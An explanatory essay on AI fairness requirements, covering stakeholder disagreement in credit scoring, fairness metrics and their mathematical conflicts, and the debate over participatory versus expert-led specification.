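# Who decides what counts as unfair or harmful AI behaviour: stakeholder disagreement and participatory fairness requirements

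## What a fairness requirement is and whom it concerns

A fairness requirement is a written condition, checkable at least in part, that an AI system must meet to count as fair in a given use. These requirements matter most when a system makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. They are hard to write because the people who build, buy and use a system, and the people subject to its decisions, often disagree about which of its behaviours are unfair or harmful. One proposal is to treat the problem like public policy by gathering demands from everyone concerned, reviewing them together and writing down the result.

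### One credit model, four complaints

Credit scoring is a clear and consequential example of the disagreement. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classes it as high-risk because it determines people's access to financial resources.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out its allegations against Earnest Operations in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company used AI models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. One model used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's school, which the office alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some people over their immigration status, sent inaccurate rejection notices, and had never tested its models for disparate impact, where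 a practice disadvantages one group regardless of intent.

Other people might object to different things in a model of this kind than the regulator did. A rejected applicant who has never missed a payment would probably complain that the lender judged her by strangers' defaults, or that the letter gave her the wrong reason. She cannot see approval rates by race. The lender's managers would worry about bad loans and losing good customers to competitors, and the school variable would bother them mainly if it predicted badly or brought a lawsuit. An engineer might look first at the training data, because the office alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions, which an engineer would consider bad labels. All four could be right, but correcting the letters would not change the approval rates, and dropping the school variable would leave the labels as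 arbitrary as before.

Regulators also disagree with each other. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, gave up disparate impact as a tool under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against credit discrimination. Under its new rule, lenders will face discrimination claims only where emails or other documents show intent, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The bureau removed an "effects test" that had been in its credit regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), from Congress's audit office, summarises the bureau's forecast that some consumers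 may get lower prices and faster applications, while others may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to stop the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the law center that represents them. For now, using a school-default variable can be a central charge in Massachusetts, while the federal credit regulator does not treat it as an offence without evidence of intent.

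### Stakeholders, requirements and elicitation

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, runs, pays for, uses or is affected by an AI system. An affected person is a stakeholder whom the system makes decisions about or whom its output affects. Affected people usually have no AI expertise. The applicant is an affected person, while the manager, the engineer and the regulator are stakeholders with other roles.

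The *Glossary* from AEQUITAS, a project on AI fairness, lists questions for identifying everyone a fairness requirement concerns. Who could the unfairness harm, directly or indirectly, and who could benefit from it? Who makes the final decision to use the system, and who audits it? Who knows the field, and who will work with the system every day? The question about benefit is easy to forget, but applicants whom a skewed model favours are also affected, even though they may have no complaint.

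Elicitation means drawing out from people what they want a system to do or not do. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), a joint standard of two international standards bodies and an engineers' association, provides the official vocabulary for this work. It defines a requirement as a statement that precisely and unambiguously expresses a need with its constraints and conditions. Its definition of elicitation covers only the needs of customers and end users. For a credit model that a bank buys, the customer is the bank and the end user is a loan officer. The standard's examples of stakeholders include trainers, maintainers and regulatory bodies, but not the people a system assesses. The list is explicitly open-ended, so a team can include loan applicants, but one that follows the wording literally can finish its elicitation without speaking to any.

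Engineers write requirements before they build so that the builder has a goal and the buyer has something to test against, and because a written requirement is cheaper to change than a system in use. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish between verification, which confirms that the requirements are well-formed, and validation, which confirms that they define the right system as the stakeholders intended it. Validation is difficult for fairness requirements because the answer depends on which stakeholders' intentions count.

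Another reason to start early is specific to fairness. Fairness is a "non-functional" requirement, like speed or security, meaning that it concerns how well a system does its job rather than what the job is. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* that unfairness often comes from assumptions in the data, the requirements or the design, and that standard testing can miss it. Software can therefore appear to work while giving some group unjust results.

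Fairness is harder to specify than speed or accuracy. A speed requirement can simply state that the system must answer within one second. Accuracy takes more thought, but engineers share common measures for it, such as the F1 score, which combines how many of a system's alarms are correct with how many real cases it catches. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, contrast this with fairness, which has no universal definition and depends heavily on context.

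Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give an example of a flawed requirement, which tells a loan system to treat applicants fairly regardless of their "financial background". Nobody can test this requirement, because "fairly" could refer to approval rates, errors or something else, and "financial background" might cover income, work history or address. Taken literally, it would also stop a lender from considering income, which is central to a lending decision.

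Better drafting solves only part of this problem. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter, treats fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people may share it in the abstract and still disagree about what it requires. The chapter distinguishes procedural fairness, which concerns how someone reaches a decision, from substantive fairness, which concerns the decision's results. A machine that fines every speeding driver by the same rule is consistent, but it also fines a driver rushing to a sick relative in hospital. The old precept "treat like cases alike" doesn't specify which cases are alike, which is usually what people disagree about.

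### Counting the errors

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a system treats different groups or similar individuals. Most group metrics start from a confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that compares the system's decisions with what was true. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from one group apply for a bank loan. A model flags those it predicts will default (a "positive" result), and the bank rejects them.

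| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags (bank rejects) | 60 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) |
| Model does not flag (bank approves) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

With N for the size of the group, the table yields these quantities:

- The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the property the system predicts: (TP + FN) / N = 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
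- The flagged share is (TP + FP) / N = 150 / 1,000, or 15%. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when this share is equal in every group: (TP + FP) / N for group A = (TP + FP) / N for group B.
- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people whom the system should not flag: FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900, or 10%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of wrong flags among all flags: FP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 150, or 60%.
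- The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group: FP / N = 90 / 1,000, or 9%.

The 10%, the 60% and the 9% are all calculated from the same 90 people, but each has a different denominator and matters to a different person. An applicant who knows she would repay faces a 10% risk of wrongful rejection. Someone reviewing the rejections finds that 60% went to people who would have repaid. A neighbourhood association might prefer the 9%, which measures wrongful rejection across the whole group. When base rates differ between groups, arithmetic generally prevents a designer from making all three percentages equal across them.

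A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so the split in the top row is an estimate. Of the figures above, only the flagged share comes directly from the bank's files. This makes statistical parity easier to measure, which is a practical advantage rather than an ethical one.

Three further notions come up often. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, define equal opportunity as an equal chance of the favourable outcome for people who truly qualify for it, whatever their group. In the lender's table, this means equal false positive rates, but many papers reverse the table's labels and call the favourable outcome "positive". They say counterfactual fairness holds when a decision about someone would stay the same if only that person's protected features changed. Fairness through unawareness means the system does not use the protected trait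 as an input.

Unawareness, probably the first approach most people think of, achieves little because other data can stand in for the missing trait. Engineers call such data proxies. Ramadan and colleagues recall that in 2016 Amazon's delivery software left some neighbourhoods with African American communities out of a free-delivery service without using customers' ethnicity. They also describe a less obvious case, in which a bank lawfully uses nationality and place of birth to score money-laundering risk, then feeds that score into a second model that sets credit lines. Nationality can still shape the credit line through the risk score, even though the second model never receives it directly. The second model would also pass the counterfactual test as worded above if the tester changed the nationality but left the risk score the same.

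### The three choices inside a requirement

Anyone who writes a fairness requirement has to decide whom to protect, which metric to use and how large a gap to tolerate. Luo and colleagues distinguish these three decisions, and in practice AI experts usually make all of them.

The choice of whom to protect often follows the law, which lists traits such as age, gender and race. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that a fairness requirement go further and specify the people to protect, the traits that should not separate them, the data whose use is justified even if it disadvantages some group, and the notion of fairness that applies. Their example of justified use is refusing a driving test to blind applicants. The dispute over the school default rate in the Earnest case was also about justified use, specifically whether a school's record is informative enough about one borrower to justify the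 disadvantage its use causes a group.

The second choice is the metric, which involves choosing what to divide by, as the example of the 90 wrongly rejected applicants showed. The third is the fairness tolerance, the largest gap between groups that still counts as fair. It is easy to confuse with the decision threshold, the score above which a system flags or rejects a case. Luo and colleagues report two customary tolerances. One requires the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes to be at least 80% of the higher group's. The other allows a difference of up to 10%.

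The same model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the bank approves 85% of one group and 70% of another. The ratio is 82%, so the model passes the first test. If the 10% means percentage points, the model fails the second, because the gap is 15 points. A newspaper would probably report that the bank rejects members of the second group twice as often.

With all three choices made, the lender's requirement might say that, among applicants who would repay, the share rejected may not differ by more than three percentage points between Black, Hispanic and white applicants, and that the model may use income and existing debt but not the applicant's school. An engineer can work with this requirement, but each clause in it could be unacceptable to at least one of the four parties.

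### Harm and wrong

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) separates "unfair" from "harmful", two words often used together as if they meant the same thing. It uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is unjust treatment, a violation of what people owe one another.

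Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. If a company's software justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, the employee is harmed but not wronged. If a hiring algorithm rejects a qualified candidate because she belongs to a protected group, she is wronged even if she disliked the company, had a better offer and lost nothing. The same is true in lending. A borrower whom a bank turns down on sound evidence is harmed but not wronged, while an immigrant whom it rejects under an unjust rule is wronged but not harmed if he then borrows at a lower rate from another lender.

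A false positive rate is a poor measure of both harm and wrong, because it leaves out what the loan was worth to the applicant and what the bank owed her. The distinction also clarifies some disagreements. Two people can agree that a neutral-looking rule harms one group by denying it many loans, but disagree about whether it wrongs anyone when nobody intended that effect. Part of the American argument over disparate impact seems to be of this kind, although the CFPB bases its own case on the text of the statute.

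Diberardino and colleagues admit that Feinberg's definition has weaknesses. People can have a stake in almost anything, and someone used to bad treatment may not feel a setback that others would call obvious. Feinberg also excluded from harm what he called "hurts" and "offenses", experiences that are unpleasant but don't set back an interest. Telling offence from harm is a daily problem for a company that runs a chatbot and a modest one for a bank.

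### Allocation and content

A credit model can be unfair in how it allocates loans, but a chatbot can harm someone by insulting them, without allocating anything. The failures in the material that Nguyen and colleagues collected include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up toxic behaviour from members of the public on social media. Diberardino and colleagues cite the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's related distinction between distributional harms, which concern rights, responsibilities and resources, and dignitary harms, which are affronts to a person's self-respect.

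Harmful content is harder to put into a requirement. A bank has a list of its applicants, but harmful text may affect the user who reads it, a third person it describes, or a group that never sees it. Many chatbots also run on general-purpose models, whose uses are mostly unknown in advance, so nobody can list everyone affected before launch.

The source of the true labels in the confusion matrix also changes. When a bank grants a loan, it eventually learns whether the borrower repays, and that outcome provides the label. A company that wants to know how often its filter wrongly blocks harmless text has no such outcome to observe. It has to ask raters, people it pays or invites to judge the outputs, and use their opinions as the true labels.

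## Why measures of fairness conflict

People can accept the same data, labels and error counts and still disagree about whether a system is fair. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of people with that rating reoffended in each group.

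In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked both sides' claims against ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both correct. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for black defendants. They were still 1.72 times higher after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, so differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap.

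### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova traced the conflict to an equation that holds for any yes/no classifier in any group. It links the base rate (p) and the false positive rate (FPR) to two other quantities:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the system misses.

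The derivation only takes counting. In a group of N people there are pN true cases, and the system catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

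If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in base rates produces different false positive rates. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups therefore had to have unequal error rates.

### Two groups, two complaints

A welfare office might use a model to choose which applications to investigate for incorrect claims. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 20% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B have made incorrect claims. The model flags 75% of these applicants in each group. The office can choose between a version with equal positive predictive value (PPV) for the two groups and a version with equal false positive rates. Group A's figures are the same in both versions.

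| | Group A | Group B, equal PPV | Group B, equal FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| True cases caught | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Honest applicants | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 100 | 200 | 75 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Share of group flagged | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |

With equal PPV, an honest applicant in group B has good reason to complain, because her chance of being investigated is one in three, compared with one in eight for an honest applicant in group A. The head of investigations would see nothing wrong, because six out of ten flags are correct in both groups.

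Equalising the false positive rates resolves her complaint but gives group A grounds for one, because 40% of its members under investigation did nothing wrong, compared with 20% in group B. Group A is no worse off in absolute terms, so its complaint is purely comparative. The difference still matters in practice, because investigators will notice that flags on group A are less reliable and may start treating the two groups differently.

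Group B could also object, because the office investigates 37.5% of its members but only 25% of group A's. Critics from both groups can cite a correct figure against the same model, much as one model in Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare screening algorithm looked biased in opposite directions. If the model flagged equal shares of both groups, its error rates would no longer be equal. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on statistical parity.

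The office can't get from the table's equal-PPV version to its equal-FPR version just by raising the decision threshold for group B, because a higher threshold would also miss more true cases. It would need a model that better distinguishes group B's honest applicants from the others. If the office required a PPV of 60% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in group B, the identity implies it would catch only about 112 of the 400 true cases, missing 72%. Chouldechova found much the same in the COMPAS data, where matching the white false positive rate at equal PPV would have meant missing around 70% of black reoffenders.

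An office can equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group if it gives up equal positive predictive value (PPV). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. The gap closed because the system wrongly flagged more people in the group that had been better off, which is probably not what most people who ask for equal error rates want.

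### When the criteria cannot all hold

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% are true cases.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in both groups.
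- Balance for the negative class: people who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The welfare example shows why. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases. Let x be the average score of honest applicants and y the average score of true cases. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

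- Group A: 800x + 200y = 200
- Group B: 600x + 400y = 400

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people.

For yes/no decisions, the identity allows an exception besides equal base rates and a perfect classifier, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives as the only two. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can miss the same share of true cases in each, though few real systems avoid all wrong flags.

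Both results also treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption because people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier. For example, applicants who expect an investigation may fill in their forms more carefully. Such changes could ease the conflict over time, but not for current applications.

### Gaps can still shrink together

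The theorem rules out meeting all the criteria at once, but a better model can narrow one gap without widening another. Suppose the welfare office buys a model that still catches 75% of true cases in each group but has a PPV of 90% in both. The false positive rates then fall to 2.1% and 5.6%, according to the identity. The gap between them shrinks from about 21 percentage points to 3.5, while PPV and the share of missed cases stay equal across the groups.

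Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, found a general rule of this kind for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. A weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in balance equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread between true cases and everyone else. The weights are largest where both groups are well represented. They call this sum the "total unfairness budget". A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one kind to another, while better accuracy reduces the total.

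Their formula for yes/no classifiers gives the welfare office a budget of 0.037 with equal PPV and 0.031 with equal false positive rates. The second figure is lower because that version makes 125 fewer errors. On COMPAS and other standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many common techniques for making models fairer largely swapped one kind of unfairness for another, and tended to increase the total when they reduced accuracy. However, unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other, so a small budget can hide two large gaps.

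Few people demand exact equality, and allowing a small tolerance also reduces the conflict. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate are possible when each may differ slightly between groups. They found many possible combinations with a tolerance of five percentage points and base rates less than 20 points apart. The better welfare model would also meet the five-point tolerance, although the groups' base rates are exactly 20 points apart. These findings are compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, because that proof describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and five points is much larger than that.

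Bell and colleagues then looked at real data. Among Taiwanese loan customers, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they could choose a list of any length that met all three criteria within tolerance. For a German exam in Ukraine, with outcome rates of 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones, they could not do this at any length. The search used the true outcomes to pick people, so its successes show that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find one by predicting those outcomes.

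Other combinations of criteria are compatible from the start. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie set out to identify the largest sets of common definitions that a yes/no classifier can satisfy together. These sets are more useful to someone drafting a requirement than a list of impossible combinations.

### The cost of errors

Stakeholders can disagree even when there is only one group, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful investigation, c_FN the cost of a missed case, and q the probability that an application is a true case. Investigating has an expected error cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and leaving the application alone has one of q × c_FN. The office should therefore flag a case when

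q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that the office has enough investigators. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad wants a threshold of 0.5. Someone who considers a wrongful investigation four times as bad as a missed case wants 0.8. If 100 applicants each have a 60% probability of being a true case, both people would expect about 60 true cases and 40 honest applicants, but the first would investigate everyone and the second would investigate no one.

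In criminal justice, the weights are often reversed. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Those ratios imply rating people high-risk when their chance of reoffending exceeds about 28% and 6%, respectively. A defendant who faces detention on a 6% risk would presumably weigh the two errors differently.

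How much a wrong flag harms someone also depends on what the institution does with it. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average difference in punishment between non-reoffenders in two groups is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With 12 extra months and rates of 33.3% and 12.5%, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate would serve 2.5 months more on average. If a high rating leads to counselling instead, the same gap might benefit them.

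Agreeing on the costs wouldn't settle the conflict between metrics, even though everyone would then face the same threshold, which looks like equal treatment. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that a single threshold generally produces unequal PPVs, even when the scores are the true probabilities. The threshold only sets a minimum, so if the people flagged in one group tend to score further above it, a larger share of that group's flags will be correct, giving it a higher PPV.

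### Disputed labels and endless subgroups

Every quantity so far depends on knowing who the true cases are. For COMPAS, the label was recorded reoffending, but the courts care about actual reoffending, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured error rates may mislead.

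The same could be true of the welfare office. Its base rates of 20% and 40% might reflect real behaviour, or the true rate might be 40% in both groups, with half of group A's cases never discovered. In the second case, past enforcement would partly explain the conflict between the criteria, and some of group A's "wrongful" flags would be correct. It is also debatable whether an honest mistake on a form should count as a true case.

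Adjusting the data doesn't necessarily help. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the team still found a disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in one trait.

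People can disagree just as much about which groups to compare. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of white women and black men, and 20% of white men and black women. If the four groups are the same size, men, women, black people and white people all have a false positive rate of 12.5%, so an audit by sex and then by race would find no difference. Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impossible, because ten yes/no traits produce 1,024 subgroups, which is more than the number of people in group A.

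Dividing people into finer groups also sharpens the conflict between metrics. Bell and colleagues showed that the largest difference in base rates between combined groups, such as black women and white men, is at least as large as the difference by race or by sex alone. Adding more metrics does not resolve the conflict either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist.

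### Putting beliefs into the formula

*Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) proposes making the disagreement part of the calculation of bias. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. Stakeholders rate how true it is that a person belongs to the group and that a set of outcomes is discriminatory. In the strictest version of the proposal, the degree of bias is the degree to which both statements are true together.

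There are several ways to combine two half-true statements, and the stakeholders choose one by answering a question in plain language about what happens when uncertain claims pile up. With s = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the results are:

| Stakeholders' view of combined claims | Rule | Degree of bias |
|---|---|---|
| No weaker than the weakest claim | the smaller of s and e | 0.5 |
| Some truth always remains | s × e | 0.3 |
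| Enough doubt makes the whole false | s + e − 1, but never below 0 | 0.1 |

The last rule also produces a fairness tolerance. Bias stays at zero until e exceeds 1 − s, so stakeholders who set group membership at 0.8 accept discrimination of up to 0.2. This tolerance at least has a stated reason, whereas developers often take the customary 20% from American employment guidelines and apply it to different problems.

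Krasanakis and Papadopoulos have not tried this method with real stakeholders. Their example uses five invented hiring outcomes with invented answers, and a small neural network that learns to reproduce those answers. When they added a clause for "business necessity", any amount of necessity above zero made the system count as completely fair under the logic they had chosen. The method makes people's assumptions visible, but someone still has to decide whose answers to include and what to do when they contradict each other.

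### A forced choice

Mathematics can show that someone must choose between criteria. If the base rates for the welfare office's two groups are 20% and 40%, an engineer can reject a draft requirement for equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates before anyone builds anything, unless the office will accept small differences between the groups or almost never flags an honest applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result also applies to human judgments of risk, so replacing the model with caseworkers would not avoid the problem.

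Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which criterion should give way, and Elzayn and Goldin call their identity descriptive, not normative. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours equal false positive rates for detention, where an error locks up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look. These suggestions are reasonable, but they rest on judgments about what each error does to people. A welfare investigation could resemble a second look if payments continue while it runs, or a punishment if they stop, and the applicant and the office may well describe it differently.

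## Arguments for and against deciding by broad participation

The welfare office has to choose between criteria that its model cannot satisfy together, and mathematics cannot determine who should make that choice. Legislators, regulators and courts could make it with advice from experts, or the people the system affects could take part. Most writers favour some mixture of the two and disagree mainly about who should have final authority over which decisions.

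### The case for law and experts

Setting fairness requirements by law treats people consistently. If each welfare office negotiated its own requirement with whoever came to its meetings, two people with identical applications could face different risks of wrongful investigation because they live in different towns.

Experts are also more likely to notice when a demand is impossible. People at a public meeting could easily ask for a set of fairness metrics that no real model can satisfy together, and a statistician would see the conflict.

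Another objection is that participants are not accountable for the rules they make. Voters can remove a legislator, and a court can overturn an agency's rule, but nobody elected the twenty people in a workshop or can remove them if their rule turns out badly.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, consumes resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. The resources it consumes include people's time. A parent with two jobs will attend fewer evening meetings than a retired accountant, so a new forum may give more influence to people who already have plenty.

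The objection about legitimacy depends on when a decision needs democratic approval. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises Himmelreich's argument before disputing it. Himmelreich thinks that coercive power, pervasive impact or involvement in a shared cooperative system could each justify the burdens of participation, but that AI adds none of them. For example, a welfare office could already demand bank statements before it used an AI model. If that power needs justifying, the justification belongs in the law that governs the office.

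Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts all use it. This is a very broad use of "coercion", since nobody can really opt out of electricity either. Their stronger reply is that developers build values into a system when they define what counts as fair, and the definition affects particular groups. A legislature may have authorised the office to investigate claims, but it was people inside the project, not legislators, whose choices gave honest applicants in group B a one-in-three chance of investigation.

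Laws often leave such choices open, for example by forbidding discrimination without naming a metric or a tolerance. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes the EU's draft AI law of that year, which allowed technical solutions to come from standards or from general engineering knowledge "at the discretion of the provider". Leaving these choices to law can therefore mean leaving them to the provider, whom voters can't remove either.

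Rather than defend that outcome, Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A welfare agency might, for example, publish its proposed tolerance, invite comments and answer to parliament for the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups to take part, not everybody, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may still have drawbacks. In a response published by Publix to the worry that democracies ignore expertise, Zimmermann argues that good collective decisions about AI need more than technical expertise. An engineer can show that two fairness criteria conflict, but has no special knowledge of how bad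 a wrongful investigation is.

### Three reasons to ask the people affected

Affected people know things that designers don't. A welfare applicant knows whether payments stop during an investigation, how soon the rent is due, and which question on the form people often misread. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025) cites studies in fields such as logistics, agriculture and medicine which suggest that involving frontline users can improve performance and reveal risks that developers miss.

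Frontline users often work with a system every day, but an applicant sees only her own decision and can't observe her group's false positive rate. She can describe well what an error does to someone, but is a poor source on how often errors happen. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* also says that local knowledge makes AI more effective and less harmful, but urges care over who participates and in which decisions.

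Another argument is that people have a right to a say in rules that bind them. Maas and Moreno Inglés call this the intrinsic case for participation, as opposed to the instrumental case that participation produces better systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* describes the goal as an "informed, meaningful, and powerful say over technology". The principle doesn't establish how large the say should be, since even a vote in a general election gives people a say.

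Majorities can also vote for unfair rules. Most residents of a town will never apply for welfare, so they won't be wrongly investigated, but they help pay for missed cases. If they consider a missed case four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, they will want the office to investigate anyone with more than a 20% chance of being a true case. Applicants who consider a wrongful investigation four times as bad as a missed case will want a threshold of 80%, and they will lose the vote.

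*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) argues that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. It criticises "Democratic AI", a project in which Koster and colleagues trained a system to find an economic mechanism that most people preferred. One remedy is to let participants choose only within limits set by anti-discrimination law. This concedes a good deal to those who want the law to decide, because courts then have to enforce the limits, but participants may still have many lawful metrics and tolerances to choose from.

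The last argument is the practical one that people resist a system they think was imposed on them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where researchers and trade unions worked together on how to introduce computers into the workplace. Designers learned how people did their jobs, and workers learned what the machines could do. According to a 1975 account by Nygaard and Bergo, cited in *Participatory AI*, workers resisted the change less because they had influence over it.

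That is a historical observation, made without comparing similar workplaces where workers had no influence. It also comes from a region where workers had strong unions and legal protection and could make trouble for an employer that ignored them, while rejected loan applicants have no union. An office that only wants less resistance may be satisfied with making people feel heard.

### Participation washing

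Participation washing means presenting a process as participatory when the participants have no real influence or reward. Sloane and colleagues, whose critique Elmqvist and colleagues summarise, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice:

- People participate through work when their labour improves a system, as when raters label chatbot outputs. They may have no say in what the company does with the labels.
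- In a consultation, an organisation asks for opinions and remains free to ignore them.
- Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected have real power over the system.

An organisation misleads people when it does one of the first two and claims credit for the third. A consultation can be honest if the organiser admits that it is only a consultation.

Most participatory projects seem to stop short of sharing power. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a review by Delgado and co-workers, based on published research and interviews with practitioners, which found that most participation came after developers had made the core design decisions. Corbett and co-workers applied Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation", which rises from non-participation through tokenism to citizen power, and found that most recent work on participatory AI informed or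 consulted people without giving them control. In *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) say participation still tends to be short-term and consultative, or even to mask hidden labour. Tech Policy Press's *Beyond the Facade* criticises companies that fund advisory councils but decide for themselves whether to listen to them.

Participation may still work despite these objections, but an outsider can learn very little from the word alone. Maas and Moreno Inglés want to give participation "teeth" through regulation and external audits, and to explore other forms of ownership for AI. Outsiders can check more quickly by asking what the participants could have stopped and what the organisation changed because of them.

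### Specifying a system as a political act

Dobbe and colleagues give a theoretical reason why experts can't simply work out the right specification, based on a distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy. The welfare office faces uncertainty if it doesn't know how many people in group A made incorrect claims, and better data would help. But if the community has never agreed how unequal the risk of investigation may be, the question is indeterminate, and data can't answer it because no standard exists yet.

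Dobbe and colleagues compare deciding what counts as harmful AI behaviour to the old puzzle of when a heap of sand, losing one grain at a time, stops being a heap. Someone who thinks there is an exact point will look for more information to find it. The corresponding approach in AI is to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, on the assumption that a right answer already exists. They think this approach works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would amount to surveillance.

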